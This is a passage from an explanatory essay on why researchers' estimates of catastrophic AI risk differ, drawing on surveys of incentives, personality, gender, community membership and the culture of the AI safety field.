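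A proper test for AI would involve asking engineers, managers and investors for a range as well as a best guess. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 50% is much less certain than someone who puts it between 9% and 11%, even if both give 10% as their best guess.

### Which way money pushes in AI

Chemical companies usually gain when people think their products are safe, but AI companies can gain from alarm as well as reassurance, because the danger of a technology also suggests that it is powerful. Other groups also have a stake in how people see AI's risks.

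| Group | Reasons to play the risk down | Reasons to play the risk up |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Salary and shares that a slowdown could reduce; wanting to feel good about their work | Wanting their work to seem historic; fitting in at a company whose leaders warn of disaster |
| Founders and investors | Avoiding bans, lawsuits and nervous customers | Higher valuations; attention; rules that smaller rivals can't afford |
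| Safety researchers | Credibility with sceptical colleagues | Jobs and grants that depend on people taking the risk seriously |
| Academics | Avoiding a reputation for wild claims; winning money and attention back from AI companies | Grants for safety research; invitations to advise governments and speak to the press |

Safety researchers arguably have the most direct stake in people taking the risk seriously, since many of their jobs would disappear if everyone decided it was negligible. Money is a poor explanation for why they entered the field, because many could probably earn more by making AI systems more capable. But it could make them slower to change their minds once they have spent ten years on the work and have staff to pay.

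Academics have reason to resent the companies' influence. Most researchers in the UCL survey, who were mainly academics, thought the technology industry has too much influence on research priorities. A professor who sees talk of superintelligence as hype may be right, but she also stands to gain if governments stop treating a few companies as the only experts.

The same survey asked whether companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on public text or images. AI companies would save a great deal of money and trouble if they didn't need permission, yet 43% of researchers in industry said they should need it, compared with 47% of those in academic roles. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors. This is evidence against the idea that employers' interests strongly influence researchers' views in general. Like the equal medians for extinction,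 it is weaker evidence about the leading companies.

An employer could also influence a researcher's views on risk without changing her P(doom). A researcher who believes that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone can stay at an AI company with a clear conscience if she also believes that a less careful rival would take its place, or that her team makes the outcome less likely. Those beliefs justify staying better than a low probability would, especially at a company whose leaders also say the risk is high. Surveys that ask only for the probability would miss any bias in those beliefs. A better survey would also ask how much the employer's work raises or lowers the risk, and what would happen if the company stopped.

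### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics often argue that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) sets out a related argument that the leading companies could benefit from the slowdown Dario Amodei proposed in September and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. A voluntary slowdown could head off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The leading companies would also have time to earn back what they had spent. The article adds that a pause could disguise a plateau in performance, but there has been no sign of one.

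The remaining points are plausible, but they show only that companies could benefit from a slowdown. Warnings also give legislators reasons to impose rules that the companies would not have chosen, and they may put off customers and recruits. Companies under competitive pressure have often had more reason to hide dangers than to advertise them. The same article gives the example of Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

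The usual reply to the marketing argument is that some employees, such as Jacob Coxon, have given up shares to resign. This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings are lies.

It is a weaker reply to the claim that the warnings are sincere but biased. The students who guessed the judge's award weren't lying either. A founder who has spent years persuading investors that a technology is powerful may honestly overestimate it, and staff who hear the same case every day may come to believe it too. An employee who resigns over that belief has shown that it is sincere, but not that it is unbiased. The marketing argument also does little to explain why people with no shares in an AI company give warnings, or why many researchers expressed concern in surveys long before most of today's AI companies were worth much.

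### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented case of an AI company using money to discourage criticism occurred at OpenAI. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

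After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms and released former employees from them. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but his refusal is still good evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

Agreements like these affect what people say much more directly than what they believe, and they suppress only criticism. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 40 of them critical of its approach to safety and 60 content with it. Without restrictions, a quarter of each group would speak publicly, which makes 10 critics and 15 supporters. If an agreement silences eight of the critics, two critics and 15 supporters remain, and the share of critics among those who speak falls from 40% to 12% without anyone changing their mind.

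The silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied. The case is less informative about people who left later or worked elsewhere. It also weakens the idea that OpenAI welcomed all alarm as free publicity, since the agreements covered criticism of the company, which would include warnings that it was being reckless.

### Influence, selection and inside information

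Any difference in views between people at AI companies and people elsewhere could have the same three causes as the split between frontier staff and academics: the job changes people's views, people with certain views are more likely to end up in the job, or employees have inside information. Only inside information would give outsiders a reason to move towards the employees' view.

Selection alone can produce large differences in either direction. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new machine-learning graduates are concerned about catastrophic risk. If 10% of the concerned graduates and 20% of the others join AI companies, 18% of the recruits are concerned. If the rates are reversed, perhaps because a company's reputation for safety attracts people who want to help, 46% are. Different companies may attract different people, so an average for "industry" could match the average for universities even if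 selection was strong at every company.

Surveying people before and after they change jobs would help to measure selection. Suppose 60% of a company's researchers are concerned, compared with 40% of academics, and 52% of the company's researchers were already concerned when they accepted their offers. If academics' views stayed the same in the meantime, selection accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points, and something that happened later accounts for the other 8. Academics need to be surveyed over the same period because a frightening new model could raise concern everywhere.

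The remaining 8 points could still come from either influence or information, since new employees get both. Some groups have one without the other, or nearly so:

| Group | Chose to work at the company | Has money at stake | Sees unreleased systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | No | Usually little | Rarely |
| People who have accepted an offer but not started | Yes | Soon | No |
| Outside testers with special access | No | Perhaps future contracts | Yes |
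| Recent leavers who have sold their shares | Yes | Little | Until recently |
| Current staff with shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If outside testers held much the same views as current staff, inside information would be the most likely explanation, but influence or selection would be more likely if they largely agreed with academics instead. All of these comparisons are imperfect. For example, companies may choose testers they expect to be sympathetic, and employees may leave because they disagree.

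An experiment could test for influence more directly by using the method that worked on the law case. Researchers could ask a random half of a company's staff to list the weaknesses in the company's position on AI risk before giving their own estimates, and do the same with academics and the views common in their departments. If the two groups' estimates moved closer together, some of the original gap probably came from selective attention to evidence rather than from what either group knew.

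Changes in the value or availability of shares offer another test, because they affect an employee's stake but not their job or access to information. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which will eventually make it easier for many of its staff to sell theirs. A study could survey the same employees before and after they became free to sell. It should compare them by when they could sell rather than whether they did, because worried employees might sell sooner.

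## Risk tolerance, sensation seeking and other personality traits

No published study of AI researchers in general seems to have tested the common suspicion that people who enjoy danger build AI while anxious people warn about it. Such a study would compare researchers' views on catastrophic risk with their risk tolerance or their sensation seeking, which is the appetite for new and intense experience and the readiness to take risks for it. The case that temperament shapes these views therefore rests on inference from other groups, such as entrepreneurs and the general public.

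Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and included a standard questionnaire on risk-taking. Fewer than 15% scored 4 or more out of 5, which Berg and colleagues took as a sign that alignment researchers are not great risk-takers. But they did not compare this figure with the general public's, which might be similar. If the public's scores followed a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.9, about 13% would score 4 or more.

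Berg and colleagues did not report whether the more cautious researchers were also more concerned about catastrophe, but they published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check. More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so there is some disagreement that risk tolerance might predict.

### How psychologists measure an appetite for risk

The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman, who developed the idea of sensation seeking in the 1960s, divided it into four parts. Thrill and adventure seeking is the wish to do physically dangerous things, such as parachuting. Experience seeking is the wish for new sensations and ideas, for example through travel, art or unusual company. Disinhibition is the wish to act without restraint, for example at wild parties or by drinking heavily. Boredom susceptibility is a dislike of routine and predictable people. The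 best-known version of his questionnaire has ten items for each part.

A total score for sensation seeking could hide the traits that matter in a researcher. Someone may join an AI company because they are eager for new ideas, yet have no interest in skydiving.

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, introduced the DOSPERT questionnaire, which covers risks in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. People rate how likely they would be to do various risky things. In the full version, which the website *DOSPERT Scale* describes, they also rate how risky each activity seems and how much benefit they would expect from it. Researchers can then estimate how a person combines the two:

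likelihood of doing it = *a* × expected benefit + *b* × perceived risk + *c*

The weight *b* is the person's attitude to perceived risk and is usually negative. Suppose a woman has *a* = 1, *b* = −0.5 and *c* = 0. She rates rock climbing 6 for benefit and 3 for risk, which gives 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. She rates buying shares 3 for benefit and 6 for risk, which gives 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. She looks bolder in sport than with money, although she gives risk the same weight in both. Blais and Weber found that such differences in perceived benefit and risk explain much of why people are bolder in some areas than in others.

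Under the same equation, a founder might press ahead with AI because he expects enormous benefits, sees little danger, or gives danger little weight, and only the last of these is risk tolerance.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, looked for a general appetite for risk behind these differences. They gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of three kinds: ratings of their own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and laboratory tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The measures agreed poorly, so people who choose riskier lotteries in a laboratory are barely more likely than others to call themselves risk-takers. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives the average correlations as 0.08 to 0.20 between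 measures of the same kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds.

Frey and colleagues still found a general factor, a tendency that runs through many of the measures much as general intelligence runs through different mental tests. According to a University of Basel summary, this factor accounts for 61% of the explained variance and was highly stable over six months. The 61% is a share of the differences between people that the statistical model could explain, not of all the differences. If the model explained 40% of all the differences, for example, the general factor would account for about 24% of them.

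Questionnaires also give more stable results than laboratory tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference. Self-ratings and self-reported habits were almost as stable over time as scores for other personality traits, while behaviour in tasks was much less stable.

An unreliable measure of risk tolerance makes it harder to detect real links with AI researchers' attitudes. Suppose risk tolerance correlates at −0.2 with concern about catastrophe, but half the variation in test scores is random noise. The observed correlation would shrink to about −0.14. A study would need about 390 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, twice as many as with a perfect measure.

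General risk tolerance may also add little to what more specific traits predict. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people 19 questions about how often they took real-life risks. Impulsivity was the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, followed by sensation seeking at 0.20. General risk preference no longer improved the prediction once the analysis included these traits and people's attitudes to particular kinds of risk. Impulsivity probably matters less for training an AI model, which takes months of planning, than for smoking or reckless driving. But the result is a reason to be cautious about explaining a particular decision by a general love of risk.

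### Founders and executives

Founders seem to be somewhat bolder than other people. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton reported in 2019 that founders of young companies were more tolerant of risk than employees. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Stewart and Roth found that entrepreneurs were more inclined to take risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who wanted their businesses to grow. Miner and Raju disputed this in 2004, citing studies in which entrepreneurs appeared more cautious than managers. Participants in those studies completed unfinished sentences instead of rating themselves.

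Risk tolerance may also affect whether people start companies more than whether they succeed. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Zhao, Seibert and Lumpkin found that people with a higher risk propensity were more likely to intend to start a business, but found no link between risk propensity and business performance. The founders of today's leading AI companies have come through years of competition, but they are not necessarily more willing to take risks than other founders.

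Finance researchers have used a private pilot's licence as a sign that a chief executive has a taste for risk. Cain and McKeon reported in 2016 that companies run by licensed pilots had more debt, made more acquisitions and had more volatile share prices. Sunder, Sunder and Zhang found in 2017 that such companies were also more successful at innovation, as measured by patents and patent citations. Personal boldness may carry over into business decisions, or boards that want an adventurous strategy may choose adventurous people. Neither study measured how likely the pilots thought a disaster was.

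There seems to be no comparable evidence on machine-learning engineers, who far outnumber founders.

Even if AI founders are unusually bold, the effect on their concern could be small. Suppose they stand 0.5 standard deviations above average in risk tolerance, and that this trait correlates at −0.2 with concern about catastrophic risk. The trait then shifts their average concern by

0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 standard deviations.

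If half of all researchers count as concerned, and concern follows a bell curve, about 46% of founders would count as concerned. A survey would need nearly 1,600 founders, and as many other people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Even among people two standard deviations above average in boldness, who are bolder than about 98% of people, about a third would still count as concerned.

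Amodei, Altman and Musk have mentioned risk estimates higher than the median published researcher's, which doesn't suggest that boldness makes famous founders less worried. If a taste for danger has influenced these three, it is more likely to have affected how much risk they accept than their estimates of it.

### Danger to oneself and danger to everyone

People who enjoy taking risks themselves can still be cautious when others could be harmed, so sensation seeking may not predict attitudes toward catastrophic AI risk. A climber chooses the danger, enjoys the climb and is the one hurt in a fall, whereas someone who builds a dangerous AI system exposes eight billion people who did not choose the risk and will not share the excitement.

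In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts risks roughly 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Later researchers questioned the comparison, partly because voluntary activities also tend to be more familiar and easier to control. An AI catastrophe, unlike skiing, would be involuntary, unfamiliar and hard to control. The ethical questions in the DOSPERT risk-taking questionnaire, some of which concern harm to other people, may predict attitudes toward AI better than its questions about sport.

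Boldness might also make people more willing to act on their concern. DOSPERT's social risks include speaking up about an unpopular issue at work and choosing an enjoyable career over a more secure one. Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo were prepared to lose money over their concerns. A bold researcher might therefore be less worried than a timid colleague but more likely to resign in protest.

Cautious people don't always want to slow AI development. Risk aversion makes a person give more weight to danger, but it doesn't determine which danger she thinks about. She may want AI quickly because she is afraid of dying of cancer, or of her country losing a war to a better-armed rival.

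### What personality predicts about attitudes to AI

Most research on personality and AI covers the general public and AI's risks in general. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 German adults. Each person rated 15 developments from a list of 71, which ranged from AI carrying out medical diagnoses to AI destroying humanity. The table shows how people's characteristics correlated with their average ratings. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

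| Characteristic | Expecting the developments within ten years | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | – | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Readiness to use new technology | – | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Readiness to use AI | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.14 | – | – |

All these links are weak. Age and gender together accounted for 4% of the variation in perceived risk, and adding the two kinds of readiness raised this to 6%.

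The researchers also asked people how willing they were to take risks, because they expected cautious people to see more danger in AI. They did not report the correlation, and risk-taking is missing from their list of significant ones. The study was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.09, so any link with perceived risk was probably weaker than that. This is some evidence that people's attitude to risk does not strongly shape how dangerous they think AI is. But the researchers measured the trait with a single question, and most of the 71 developments were far from catastrophic.

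People who scored higher on openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, expected more of the developments to happen but did not see them as riskier. If the same is true of AI researchers, the more open ones may find it easier to believe that AGI will happen without being more frightened of it.

*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of 298 people, found that agreeable people were more positive about AI, while those inclined to believe in conspiracies were more negative. Neither result is much evidence of how people view extinction risk, because someone who suspects governments of using AI to spy on citizens may have a low opinion of AI without expecting it to cause human extinction.

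AI experts seem to give less weight to AI's risks than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the German sample with 119 academic AI experts who rated the same developments. The experts' overall view of AI depended about three times as much on the benefits they saw as on the risks, compared with about twice as much for the public.

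This could be a sign of risk tolerance among experts, but they might also expect engineers to fix the problems. The research team recruited many of the experts through its own contacts and did not measure their general willingness to take risks. Experts were also less inclined to assume that whatever is useful must be safe. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.30 among experts and −0.64 among the public. This fits the survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which many more scientists than members of the public expected both high risks and high benefits.

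### Why women are often warier of AI

Researchers have tested risk tolerance most directly as an explanation for why women and men view AI differently. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 3,049 Americans and Canadians to rate, on a scale up to 10, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. According to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages are below the middle of the scale. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) says women are about 11% more likely than men to think the risks are greater, but the 11% appears to be the difference between the two averages.

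To measure risk tolerance, the researchers offered people an imaginary choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so anyone even slightly averse to risk should take the certain money. The researchers concluded that women's greater risk aversion helped to explain the gap between women and men. Exposure to AI's effects on jobs, which they estimated from people's education and occupation, also helped to explain it.

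An experiment in the same survey gives stronger evidence. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how participants read about a company adopting generative AI, with varying probabilities that this would be good for its workforce overall. When the benefit was certain, men and women supported adoption about equally, but as the probability fell, women's support fell more sharply. Women therefore reacted more strongly to uncertainty about AI's effects, rather than simply disliking AI more.

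A difference in general risk tolerance could still explain only part of the gap between women and men. If women were 0.3 standard deviations less risk tolerant than men, and risk tolerance correlated at −0.2 with seeing AI as risky, the resulting gap would be 0.06 standard deviations. If the answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the observed gap of 0.49 points would be about 0.2 standard deviations, more than three times as large.

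Results from other surveys are mixed. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* reports that women felt more anxious about AI than men and viewed it less positively, while the German survey found no significant difference between men and women in perceived risk.

Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* that women's hesitation about AI may be a reasonable response to unresolved harms. Men's attitude should therefore not be treated as the neutral one. In the two British government surveys they analysed, which had 9,172 respondents in total, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on society, such as harm to mental health. Men and women may therefore differ in how they act on a worry as well as in how worried they are.

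These results may not apply to women who work in AI. Women who choose a mostly male field may be bolder than most women, and the women in AI Impacts' survey tended to expect less extreme outcomes than the men. The experiment also dealt with jobs at one company, so it doesn't show how men and women would respond to uncertainty about human survival.

### The white male effect

American research on older hazards suggests that a difference in perceived risk between men and women can come mainly from one group of men. In 1994, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the risk of 25 hazards, including nuclear waste and pesticides. On average, white men gave lower ratings than white women and than men and women of other races. This pattern became known as the white male effect.

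The difference in perceived risk between white men and other respondents came largely from about 30% of the white men, who thought nearly every risk was very low. These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than other respondents, and more inclined to trust experts and institutions. The other 70% were much closer to everyone else, which a biological difference between the sexes would not easily explain.

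White men tend to rate many risks lower than other people do, a pattern known as the white male effect. In 2007, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how values affect beliefs about risk, proposed an explanation with several colleagues. They argued that people gain respect within their own group by filling certain roles. Among white men who favour social hierarchy and individual freedom, those roles often involve business, industry or guns. A claim that factories or guns are dangerous threatens these men's standing, so they have a motive to reject it. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. In his team's survey of about 1,800 Americans, these differences in outlook largely accounted for the white male effect.

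Evidence from Sweden also counts against a purely biological explanation. Olofsson and Rashid reported in 2011 that Swedish men and women perceived risks similarly, while people from foreign backgrounds saw greater risks than native Swedes. The researchers suggested that inequality between groups matters more to risk perception than sex does.

Being a man evidently doesn't stop someone from worrying about AI, since 84% of the alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' survey were male. This makes it harder to apply the white male effect to AI, even though men hold most of the senior jobs and many of them are rich and highly educated. However, about 55% of the survey's sample called themselves politically progressive, and Kahan wouldn't expect progressive men to dismiss a technology's dangers.

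Under Kahan's account, engineers have a motive to reject warnings about powerful models if their colleagues admire them for building those models, but to reject reassurance if their colleagues respect alarm.

The pattern from older hazards may not hold for AI among the public either. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that more conservative people saw greater risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. For AI in general, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Men saw less risk than women in all three cases, even after the analysis controlled for conservatism. The white men who dismissed most hazards in the 1994 survey were unusually conservative, but conservatism is unlikely to explain why men see less risk in AI.

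### Thrill seekers and worriers

People on both sides of the AI debate can use temperament to dismiss their opponents, calling the worried anxious or the unworried thrill seekers who would gamble with everyone's life. The forum post *How much do personal biases in risk assessment affect...* offers the guess that concern is highest among anxious people who distrust strangers and lowest among trusting people who love thrills.

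Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general public on neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions. They suggested that this sensitivity may be part of what draws people to AI safety. The high average is notable because the sample was 84% male and men usually score lower on neuroticism than women.

But most of these researchers were under 30, and neuroticism tends to decline with age. Berg and colleagues took their figures for the public from the paper that validated the questionnaire, so the two groups could differ in age and much else. Machine-learning researchers of the same age who don't work on safety would make a better comparison. The concern could also cause the anxiety, since a researcher who has concluded that AI may kill her children has good reason to report that she worries a lot.

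The sample may also have been unusual, since nearly everyone in it came through the forum LessWrong. One reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account of the same project, had quit the questionnaire partway through and suspected that most people who finished it were junior. The survey team replied that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

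The researchers were also more extraverted and more open to new experience than the public, and some leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament. These traits fit the picture of nervous pessimists less well. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) summarises earlier research linking openness to more risk-taking and neuroticism to less. The researchers scored high on both, so these two traits don't clearly predict how cautious they should be.

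Berg and colleagues also used all the trait scores together to predict researchers' opinions significantly better than chance, though such predictions can still be wrong about many people. The most useful score for predicting support for a pause in AI development was how much a person valued liberty, ahead of neuroticism and risk-taking. The method ranks the scores by usefulness but doesn't show whether people who valued liberty were more or less likely to want a pause.

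A larger survey of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good, found that personality had little to do with which causes they favoured. A member of the survey team called the links "only small" in the discussion of *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*. Many effective altruists care about reducing the risk from AI, while others prefer to work on global poverty or animal welfare, so if anxiety strongly affected concern about AI, the survey might have shown it.

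The other half of the theory, that people who aren't worried are thrill seekers, has even less support. Nobody seems to have shown that sceptical AI researchers enjoy danger more than worried ones do. In the 2025 interviews, academics doubted an intelligence explosion more than staff at frontier companies did, even though a university job seems an unlikely choice for someone who craves excitement.

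The forum poster asked readers to describe their own concern about AI and their tolerance for risk. Only four descriptions followed, including the poster's own. The poster was prone to anxiety, avoided risks and was highly concerned, as the theory predicts. But a former professional poker player who climbed, went scuba diving and stayed very calm in emergencies also had a level of concern about AI that was "extremely high compared to the general public".

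## Communities, politics and shared outlooks

Temperament seems to explain little of the disagreement about catastrophic risk, but community membership is associated with much larger differences. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 a median probability of 25%. Among published AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, the median was 5%. This gap may exist because worried people are more likely to join the safety community, because members persuade one another, or because they defer to the same few authorities.

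### Four communities

Effective altruism began with causes such as malaria nets but took up AI risk early, and its donors now fund much of the work in that area. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason and make decisions. Its main forum is LessWrong.

The AI safety field grew partly out of effective altruism and rationalism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many prominent researchers credit his writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until recently. Safety researchers now work in companies, universities and nonprofits, and many are neither effective altruists nor rationalists.

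*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) traces the AI ethics community to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. Its members concentrate on harms that AI already causes, especially to disadvantaged groups. Many of them argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from those harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. Engineers sometimes complain that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. People in AI ethics may doubt that AI will cause extinction but still want much stricter rules for AI.

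Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan writes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and blames those who want delay for the deaths of people AI could have saved. Nobody seems to have surveyed accelerationists about extinction risk. Some may assign extinction a substantial probability and think the benefits are worth the risk.

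Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by examining who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 safety or ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same camp, compared with roughly half expected by chance. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

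The divide is real, but Roytburg and Miller overstate it when they describe those 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or ethics. By their own count, 51% of authors in the network had published work matching keywords from both fields. Their separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) produce 83.1% overall only if the calculation has two groups, so it must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a single field. The safety papers also include work on robustness and security, whose authors may have no particular view on extinction.

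### How large the gap is

The 59 respondents to the 2026 survey were attending the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in the field, and had agreed to share their answers publicly. Their mean answer was 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%, and three quarters gave at least 14%. When AI Impacts asked published researchers about AI causing a similar outcome within 100 years, only 41% gave at least 10%.

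Unlike the other question, the summit's did not mention AI, so the 25% is not purely an estimate of the risk from AI. One respondent's probability came mostly from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. The gap is also smaller between the means (a factor of 2.4) than between the medians (a factor of five).

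The organisers warned that their sample probably over-represented people who had already decided these risks deserved attention. A critic in the field estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also objected that attendees had received memos by influential figures before the poll. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

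An older survey shows how much estimates of AI risk depend on who answers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median answer to one question was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. This outcome is broader than extinction, since a pleasant future that fell far short of its potential could count.

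Five of the 27 people who named their employer worked at MIRI, and their median estimate was 70%, compared with 26% among OpenAI staff. That difference within the safety field is larger than the gap between the summit's attendees and published researchers, though it is based on very few people. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer. Bensinger also acknowledged that knowing he thought the risk was high might have influenced respondents.

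Another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations at around the same time and got a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The form may also have affected the median, since it offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%.

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
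| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| Second survey of the safety field, about 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 | AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

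The medians for the safety field are all higher than those for published researchers, but the surveys differ too much in wording and recruitment for the table to show a trend.

### Two ideas of caution

Safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers may also differ in what they think it means to be careful. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many cars as expected will pay to cross, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, and that most of them will be fifteen-ton trucks.

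Navaie (2026) draws a similar contrast in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, so a system that works 99.9% of the time may count as excellent. Alignment researchers, like aircraft designers, have to worry about the other 0.1%.

A researcher who wants solid evidence before predicting a catastrophe could read the same inconclusive papers as one who wants solid evidence before ruling it out, and come away much less concerned. This would fit a pilot study in which machine-learning researchers disliked safety texts that were philosophical or lacked experiments, but nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

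### The culture of the safety field

The best-known outside study of the AI safety field, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), examined the field's online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, and that recruiting people and producing research reinforced each other.

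They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Her reading, her career plan and her colleagues' ideas all come from one network. Forecasts can influence newcomers in a similar way, since they can adopt a published date for AGI as their own.

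Ahmed told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that she and her colleagues began the study in 2022 partly because of the money entering the field. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then funding it through his FTX Future Fund. Some of the fund's grants freed computer science professors from teaching, and Ahmed said the professors took the money without looking into the ideas behind it. She had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

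Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed with his company, but the field still depends on a few donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. Such funding gives recipients a stake in the outcome, and it could also determine which researchers can afford to stay in the field.

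The field also relies heavily on trust. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%.

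Ahmed and colleagues describe how ideas could spread through the field, but they did not measure whether forums or grants changed anyone's estimate of the risk. They also did not compare the field with other sciences, many of which have clubs, prizes and dominant funders. Their own paper was published in a way rather similar to the work of safety researchers who avoid mainstream journals. It appeared in a special issue whose editors had gathered work that was hard to publish elsewhere, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers.

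On LessWrong, a post sharing the study's abstract and introduction received only three comments, one of which complained that neither stated a main finding. People in the field have answered the general charge of insularity more fully. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow when AI changes so quickly. Others accept some of the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 safety experts, lists insularity and a lack of independent thought among the mistakes they saw in their own community.

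### Whether concern comes from an ideology

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a family of seven ideologies drives both the attempt to build AGI and the fear of it. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists think our effects on the distant future matter enormously. Torres was part of this community for ten years, and much of their work there was on AI safety.

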